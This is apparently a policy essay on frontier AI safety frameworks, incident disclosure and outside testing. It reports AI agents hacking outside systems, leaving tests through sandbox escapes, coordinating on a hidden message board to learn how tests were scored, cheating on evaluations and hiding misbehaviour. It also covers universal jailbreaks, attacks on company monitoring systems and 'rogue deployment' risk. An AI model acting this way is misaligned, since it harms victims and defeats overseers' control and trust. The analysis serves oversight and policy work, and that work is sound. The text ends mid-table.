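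Google DeepMind's earlier framework defined one threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped the figure and allowed the company to consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model. Neither company clearly justified such changes. They may have found the old wording impractical, or kept stricter rules internally, but outsiders cannot tell.

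Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote in the original version that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever safety work fell too far behind. Anthropic later changed the policy and explained the changes at length.

The safety pledge in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was passing or about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds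 without equivalent protection. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

In version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the language implying it would pause. It turned its most demanding future safeguards, including protection against hostile states stealing its weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, and to try to match any rival's more effective ones if the cost was similar. It also began publishing a list of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and promised a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

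When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. The federal government had done little about safety, and Anthropic thought some of its planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

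Another reason is the incentive the old policy created. As Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have committed Anthropic to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. German banks in a similar position underestimated the risk of their loans. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did the same with its test results. But this argument counts against letting any company judge its own results. One possible remedy is to remove these consequences, and another is to have someone else make the judgement.

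### What happens near a threshold

Anthropic keeps a public log of revisions to its safety promises (Anthropic, 2026). It made several of these revisions around the time the old wording would have required the company to give something up.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. It argued, reasonably, that rushing tests makes them worse.

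In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic put the standard into effect for the first time that month. The company called the amendment minor, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the earlier version.

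The clearest case came on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do all the work of one of the company's entry-level remote researchers. Anthropic said it was becoming harder to be confident of this and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. If the model had reached that threshold, the policy would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

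To Anthropic's credit, it published a report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, although it judged that the policy didn't require one. The risk reports introduced in version 3.0 of the policy may include much of the same information. Still, the company was free to decide both where to set the threshold and whether its model had crossed it, at a time when it was finding the second question hard to answer.

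A safety threshold matters most when a model is close to it and stopping would be expensive, which is also when a company that can amend the threshold has the most reason to do so. Until then, the company gives up almost nothing by keeping a promise to pause, so several years of keeping it are weak evidence that the company would pause when it mattered. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused.

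Governments change their rules too. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed legal duties, while the companies' voluntary commitments of 2023 formally remained in place. An order that one president can cancel may last no longer than a company's promise. A statute is harder to change. A company that wanted relief from one would have to persuade legislators, and its opponents could argue against the change.

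### What critics and defenders made of the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded AI companies' safety promises were worthless. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They argue that a pause would have been a costly signal that other companies and governments would have struggled to ignore, whereas a report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like Anthropic's reports.

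On balance they came to prefer the new version, because an honest statement of what the company would do seemed better than a promise it would probably not keep. If Anthropic had kept the pledge in its policy, it could have invoked the exception and gone ahead, which would have given it a reason to argue that its model added little to the danger. Anthropic says it could also have defined the next level of safeguards so that compliance was easy. An outsider comparing the company's conduct with its policy would then have found full compliance, but Anthropic says this approach would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

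The new system still relied mostly on what Anthropic reported about itself. At first, it required outside review of risk reports only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026, the company allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board of directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This change shows that a company's power to rewrite its own standard can also lead to improvements. However, an outside review doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

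Anthropic's main defence is that one company cannot reasonably hold back while its rivals go ahead. If that is right, voluntary promises will tend to fail for the most dangerous models, where safeguards are most burdensome. Williams and Freund point out that, by this logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

### How voluntary frameworks became legal requirements

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can reasonably reply that the main purpose was to develop a practice that others, including governments, could adopt. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the principles behind them helped inform laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as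 a foundation for both state laws and the EU code.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar requirement. Companies that sign the European code must define risk levels using measurable capabilities, including at least one level that no current model has reached. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) see international approaches starting to converge and want China to require such frameworks too.

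The companies' experiments probably made these laws easier to write, because legislators could see what a framework looked like and had some evidence that developers could afford one. Anthropic also says its policy led it to build the filters it introduced in May 2025 to block help with chemical and biological weapons. If so, the policy had some practical effect before any law required one, although the company might have built the filters anyway.

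No study has compared companies under voluntary promises with similar companies under binding rules. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence a year before SB 53 took effect, and Stelling and colleagues looked only at what companies had written. Researchers could now compare the same developers before and after the law. But the developers' models, their rivals and the federal government's attitude all changed over the same period, so the law's effect would be hard to isolate.

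The laws also differ in how much they leave to the company. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The state could enforce a commitment such as "we will not release the model until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work," but it would find it very hard to show that a developer had violated "we may consult outside testers as appropriate." Companies can therefore reduce their legal risk under this kind of law by promising less.

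## What companies have reported about vulnerabilities and incidents, and when

Researchers who score AI companies' promises can count only what the companies publish, and each company decides whether to publish its failures. In 2026, several developers found that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had broken into other organisations' systems. The dates when the developers learned of these break-ins and when they told anyone else are some of the best evidence on how well voluntary reporting works.

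### What only the developer can supply

Anyone can test a released model by using it, but outsiders cannot try one that its developer uses only internally. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list the information that developers could report. It includes:

- plans for current and upcoming training runs;
- the results of safety tests;
- evidence of dangerous capabilities;
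- near misses, in which a model could have caused harm but didn't;
- occasions when the company's own safety procedures failed or staff did not follow them.

Public records don't make up for what companies leave unreported. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote their paper, but it covered only tangible harm from AI systems already in use.

Developers can know things about an AI incident that nobody else can, as a break-in at an Australian government health portal in June 2026 shows. The intruder was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found the break-in almost two months later by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The agency that ran the portal might have found traces of an intruder on its own server,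 but it could not have learned from them that the intruder was an AI researching medical spending, or whether the same agent had tried other sites.

The agency would not have learned much from a test score either. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* to an earlier incident argued that the danger develops over a sequence of actions, so evaluators need to see the whole sequence. The developer normally holds the only complete record of those actions.

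### How a report reaches someone who can act on it

Software companies have dealt with reports of security flaws for decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately before telling anyone else. The maker confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a fix. The two then agree on a date to publish the flaw, so that customers can install the fix before most attackers hear of it.

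If a software maker does nothing about a reported flaw, the finder can publish it anyway after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and makers, normally allows 45. The deadline gives makers a reason to hurry, since they could otherwise keep flaws secret indefinitely.

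This procedure doesn't fully suit AI flaws. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but a developer may only partly fix a model's weakness to a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past its safeguards. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose three changes to the procedure. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules while testing. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who kept to the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including rival developers.

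Developers can also warn each other. Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum is an industry-supported non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts by outsiders to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Sharing is voluntary, and the only public account of how well it works comes from the Forum itself. The agreement also does not include xAI or the Chinese developers, whose models may have the same flaws.

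Kolt and colleagues propose that companies give their most sensitive information, including how they train their models and what they plan to train next, only to governments and in confidence. Other developers and selected independent experts would also receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but a developer would get its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own. Some reports might go to only part of a government. For instance, only a biosecurity agency might learn that a model can help make a pathogen.

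Kolt and colleagues also say that an agency receiving reports should be able to keep secrets, understand the reports and act on them impartially. They say governments will need time and talent to build these abilities. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind and two of his co-authors worked there, so the plan comes partly from the industry that would do the reporting.

The plan leaves open when a developer should report. The trigger could be a date, such as 30 days before release, or a test result that crosses a threshold. A date is easier to check, but a threshold could catch a danger that appears early in training. However, the developer would usually be the one to say that the model had crossed the threshold.

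Companies already brief governments voluntarily. According to a Frontier Model Forum brief (2026), these exchanges may be informal and "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". This arrangement may suit early, uncertain findings that a company might not write down if it had to file them formally. It also lets a company leave out whatever it would rather not discuss.

Another Frontier Model Forum document distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority within a fixed time after something has gone wrong. It treats incident response, which means containing the damage, as a separate task that involves the people affected. In 2026 OpenAI reported a break-in by its own agent as if it had only found a flaw in someone else's software, and the confusion caused a delay.

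### Who told whom in 2026

The table gives the dates for three cases. The dates of the Hugging Face attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
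| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, a day after OpenAI's email arrived | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a test of their hacking ability had reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Sibenco. OpenAI disclosed this soon after it knew, but it had been slow to notice the intrusion. The company later admitted that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.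 If Hugging Face had also missed the intrusion, the public might have learned of it much later.

The June break-in at the Medicare web portal, which gives researchers statistics about Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened before the Hugging Face attack but took longer to come to light. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched widely for other cases in which its models had misbehaved. That search uncovered the Medicare break-in. OpenAI therefore found it only because a different victim had gone public, and nobody knows how many similar events went unnoticed at companies that had no such prompt.

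OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, using an inbox where the public can report security problems. In the email, the team described what the model had done, said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing.

OpenAI emailed an inbox suited to researchers reporting flaws in government websites, although its own agent had exploited the flaw, read non-public files and placed a small test file on the server. Services Australia handled the email as a report of a possible vulnerability. Its staff saw it on Friday 11 September, a day and a half after it arrived, and on Monday began checking whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

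By then, at least 34 days had passed since OpenAI recorded the flaw, and any other intruder could have exploited it throughout that time. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those days and the agency for about five.

The government was also slow to share the news internally. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator all learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in several weeks before that meeting, but it isn't clear whether Altman knew about it.

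Officials also wanted to control when the public found out. On 18 September, the agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". An adviser had worried that OpenAI might announce it first. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach six days later in New York. A government that has been hacked may have good reasons to stay silent briefly, such as fixing the vulnerability first, but it also has an interest in limiting its own embarrassment. If companies reported only to governments, the public would depend on officials with that interest to disclose incidents.

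In the first official account, Marles said the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". But documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request, show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

OpenAI's conduct looks better considering that it could probably have kept quiet. The tabled documents contain no sign that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before the email, and no Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI chose to tell the agency even though the event embarrassed the company. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that OpenAI later apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

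By mid-September OpenAI was also promising faster public reports. According to press coverage that an Australian official cited in an email, it would publish incidents within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure", or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost four weeks before the public heard about Medicare. But the promise lets OpenAI decide when an incident is ready, and therefore when the period begins.

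Anthropic is the only developer in the table that disclosed its own case first. On 30 July it announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. If the earliest case dates from April, at least three months passed before the public heard of it. ITPro reports that Meta also admitted after the Hugging Face attack that its AI had gone out of control.

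These announcements followed OpenAI's within weeks, and one disclosure seems to have led to others. This fits the theory that companies find it harder to stay silent once others have spoken, but it is just as possible that they hadn't looked until Hugging Face gave them a reason to.

Counting disclosed incidents would be a poor way to rank developers, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes everything will look worse than one that never searches. Until all developers have to search in the same way, a company may report no incidents because it is safe, because it has been lucky, or because it doesn't know about the incidents it has had.

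### What outsiders added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI's statement of 21 July established who was responsible. On 26 August the company published a much longer report, alongside reports from two outside organisations: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

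These findings show hundreds of agents coordinating through an unauthorised channel, which suggests that developers need to monitor what agents tell each other as well as seal their tests properly, even when each agent seems harmless by itself. The first announcement, of a single model slipping out of a test, suggested only that the test was badly sealed. The same motive could also produce this behaviour in tests unrelated to hacking, because developers score models in nearly every test they run.

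OpenAI admitted the missed warnings in its own report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also described the incident as evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls when proper safeguards are missing. Engadget adds that the main model was in a research set-up with limited protections, so the incident is weaker evidence about products that the public can buy.

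METR could read the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI held the records and gave it access. An outside investigator that depends on a company's permission can still contradict the company's account if it is free to publish, but it cannot investigate an incident the company has kept secret.

In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jessica Hebenstreit, who advises clients of the security firm IANS, says OpenAI's report told defenders to learn from the attack without saying what they could do. She thinks OpenAI should have set up and paid for a public working group on defences. Organisations that might be attacked next need a different report from the one that satisfies journalists or regulators, and OpenAI had no obligation to write it.

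### Australia's Rapid Review

The Australian government ordered a "rapid review" of the Medicare incident in September. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it withheld the findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

Most of the attention went to three recommendations, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes:

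- Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It would cover misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that the developer did not intend, as well as hacking by agents.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, including legal protection for developers that come forward.
- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. They might include a new offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

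A duty to report misaligned behaviour would cover more than data-breach law does. As far as anyone has found, the Medicare agent took no personal information, and Albanese called the privacy effects minor, so a rule that applied only to leaks of private data might not have covered the event. But the broader duty needs a careful definition. Models constantly do small things their developers didn't intend, and an agency that received a report of each one would be unable to find the serious ones.

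Accepting a recommendation to "consider" a duty also commits the government to very little, though Albanese has separately announced that he will legislate one. He wants a new regulator to enforce this duty and others, which would require companies to manage serious risks and admit independent evaluators. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet said which companies the law would cover, what counts as an incident or how quickly a company would have to report one. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

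Services Australia helped carry out the review, along with the prime minister's department, the country's cyber intelligence agency and others. Services Australia was therefore helping to judge its own performance, because it had sent the warning through a routine queue and rated the incident "low" in impact. Marles said the full report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place". Nobody outside government can check that claim, although the same government had criticised OpenAI for inadequate disclosure.

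OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting duty, and acknowledged that it was currently up to them whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A company that already reports has reason to want its rivals to have the same duty, because otherwise it alone gets the bad publicity. Kolt and colleagues had predicted this problem and suggested that companies could jointly commit to reporting and pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually as long as they reported in good faith.

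### Attackers, lawsuits, antitrust and fines

Published details of a flaw can help attackers, and AI has increased this danger. Cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warn that attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, according to Defence Connect's *AI is 'rapidly transforming' cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, HeadTopics reports. He gave no range, so the figures are best read as an indication of scale.

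This is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, and an equally good reason to tell the owner of the vulnerable system at once so that they can repair it. If an OpenAI agent could get into the Medicare portal while researching health spending, someone else's agent could have done the same during the 29 days before OpenAI sent its email. In October, Australian agencies had to take down and repair several websites after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* says an OpenAI model had found the vulnerability.

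Biological dangers are harder to disclose safely than software flaws, because nobody can patch the human body. A report that a model can help design a particular pathogen might direct attackers to both the pathogen and the model. Reporting such information confidentially to a few officials seems clearly better than publishing it. The public could still learn that a company had filed a report, so people could at least notice when one hadn't.

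Companies also fear that an honest report will be used as evidence against them. Kolt and colleagues list legal liability among the main obstacles to reporting. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability for taking part in the reporting scheme. Australia has a similar protection for cyber incidents, called limited-use protection, which restricts how officials can use voluntarily reported information in later enforcement against the company that reported it. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government extend this protection to frontier developers. The November announcement didn't mention it, although recommendation 4 of the review is similar.

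Australia also has a precedent for combining a legal duty to report with protection from liability. The Department of Home Affairs' *Appendix B Status of Horizon 1 Initiatives* lists a "no fault, no liability" obligation for businesses to report ransomware, included in the Cyber Security Act 2024. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until they pay. But a business that reports ransomware is the victim, whereas OpenAI would have been reporting what its own agent had done to somebody else, so full immunity would be hard to justify to the people harmed.

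A closer comparison is American aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about their own mistakes since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for someone who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. An AI scheme could likewise protect reports while still letting victims sue over the damage using evidence from other sources.

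NASA also removes names before it shares the lessons. Kolt and colleagues suggest doing the same for reports that go to other developers, but they admit that readers might work out who filed a report. Readers often would, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

Sharing information between rivals also raises antitrust concerns, because competition law forbids companies to coordinate on prices or output, and officials tend to be suspicious when competitors exchange confidential information. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' lawyers to set the scope of its agreement. In its 2026 brief, the Forum still asks for clearer legal protection.

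The risk depends largely on what the companies exchange. A rival learns little about a company's prices or release dates from a list of jailbreaks. An agreement by several developers to postpone their next models would carry much more risk, even if safety were the only motive. The proposal from Kolt and colleagues avoids some of this risk by sending training details and future plans only to governments. But it also limits reports to contributors, which could hurt competition because a small developer with little to contribute could miss warnings that its larger rivals get.

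Penalties may discourage reporting as well. Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a company $10 million in fines and lost business, and that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it otherwise. A company that cares only about money will stay silent unless being caught would cost it more than $50 million. If legal protection cuts the cost of admission to $2 million, that threshold falls to $10 million. If outsiders have only a 2% chance of discovering the incident, the threshold is $100 million even with the protection.

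Heavy fines need not discourage companies from reporting problems, as long as hiding a problem costs them far more than reporting it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that any fine would be large enough for companies this rich, and wants their leaders to face criminal liability. Criminal liability might make executives more careful about what their models do, but it might also make them reluctant to ask staff to search old logs, unless failing to search was itself an offence.

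A duty to report does not guarantee prompt reporting, either. Australian law requires organisations to notify the privacy regulator of serious data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the federal auditor examined 165 of Services Australia's notifications from between mid-2018 and mid-2025. The agency sent 117 of them at least 50 days after it became aware of the breach. OpenAI took less time than that to email the agency after OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare incident.

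## What outside testers find, and on whose terms they work

When a company reports its own failures late, or not at all, outsiders can partly compensate by examining its models. External testers include government bodies, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and non-profits such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. They have found problems that developers had missed or judged harmless. They needed the developer's permission for most of this work.

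### Results that differed from the developer's own

In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers, who knew the product far better than CAISI did, at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. CAISI then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computers the agent could reach and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported this itself in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) and said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

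UK AISI has built one of the world's largest safety-testing teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Much of its work is attacking safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The second model's developer could truthfully have said that its safeguards were much stronger, but a customer would also want to know that AISI had still broken them.

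Outsiders can disagree with a company's reasoning as well as its measurements. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

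METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was less conclusive. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

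METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside tester therefore relied partly on the developer's own results to answer the most important question.

Small teams have also found weaknesses in how companies monitor their AI agents. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents inside the company and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks testing. These exercises tested a safeguard that customers cannot see and gave the companies a list of problems to fix.

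In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR compared four companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). It did not claim that any agent had done this. But a company would have had little commercial reason to publish such a conclusion about itself, and no company could have examined its three rivals.

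### What companies did with the findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined whether companies act on outside testers' findings in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and divided them into 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer and might count as credible hazards under developers' own frontier safety frameworks.

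The researchers judged that 179 of the 211 adverse findings met their preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, they looked for a public document in which the company explicitly linked the finding to a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. They found no such document for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but took binding action in only one case.

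The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded. It might have kept quiet to avoid helping attackers. A company might also have rejected a finding for good reasons. The CAISI case above would count as a response only because OpenAI chose to write about it. The figure also depends on judgements about which findings were significant and which remedies were proportionate, and Casper has publicly called for stronger outside oversight.

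A customer or legislator who reads that testers broke a model's safeguards usually cannot find out whether the company fixed them. Casper and his colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and checking the fixes, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport. A modest version would require a company to reply to each serious finding by a deadline, even if only to say that it disagreed. Any details that would help attackers could go to regulators in confidence.

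### What each level of access can establish

Testers can learn different things depending on what a company lets them see. The table runs roughly from the least access to the most.

| What the tester can use | What it can establish | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | Harm that an ordinary user could bring about | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | A minimum level of capability, and some cheating | How the company tests and uses the model |
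| Training records and the model's internal workings | When a behaviour appeared, and perhaps why | Whether managers acted on it |
| Unredacted reports and test results | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Anything the company left out of the files |
| Monitoring systems and records of internal use | What agents did, and whether the company would have noticed | Why managers accepted the risk |
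| Staff, offices and internal discussions | Whether the company follows its own rules | Whatever staff are afraid to say |

In the earlier hypothetical, a company's model broke into 13 of 20 practice networks. An outsider using the public model might record no break-ins, because the model would refuse. With the safeguards off and better instructions, the same outsider might record 15. The outsider might also learn from the company's test records that it ran the test four times and published the lowest score, and from an engineer that the practice networks were much harder to enter than real ones.

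The score of 15 would still be only a minimum. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do (2024)* argues that tests can show a model has at least a certain capability but cannot rule out that it has more. A tester with more time or skill might reach 18. External testing is therefore better at proving a model dangerous than at proving it safe, however much access the company gives.

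When anyone can download a model, outsiders can run many tests without the developer's permission. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for a group of American models. DeepSeek had no say over the work. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head used the results to warn against foreign AI, so it was not free from political interests even though it was independent of the developer.

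Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. METR noticed that Sol reasoned about the test it was taking, but found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour. If a later model showed far fewer of these faults, though, METR would worry that it had learned to conceal them. METR says testing shortly before release cannot settle whether a model is hiding faults, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

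The companies tend to describe outside testing more modestly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says it can confirm a company's claims, add methodological independence and supplement the company's expertise, "where appropriate". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as confirming or adding evidence to claims about capabilities and safeguards. A tester limited to checking a company's claims might never look into a danger the company has made no claims about.

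Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its model to answer them safely without making it any safer in general. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation (2025)* therefore argues that both sides need protection. Google has tried such an arrangement with AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage runs. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google staff wrote of the pilot that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most in tests of hacking ability and tests by governments.

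### How much an audit leaves to trust

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusion | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
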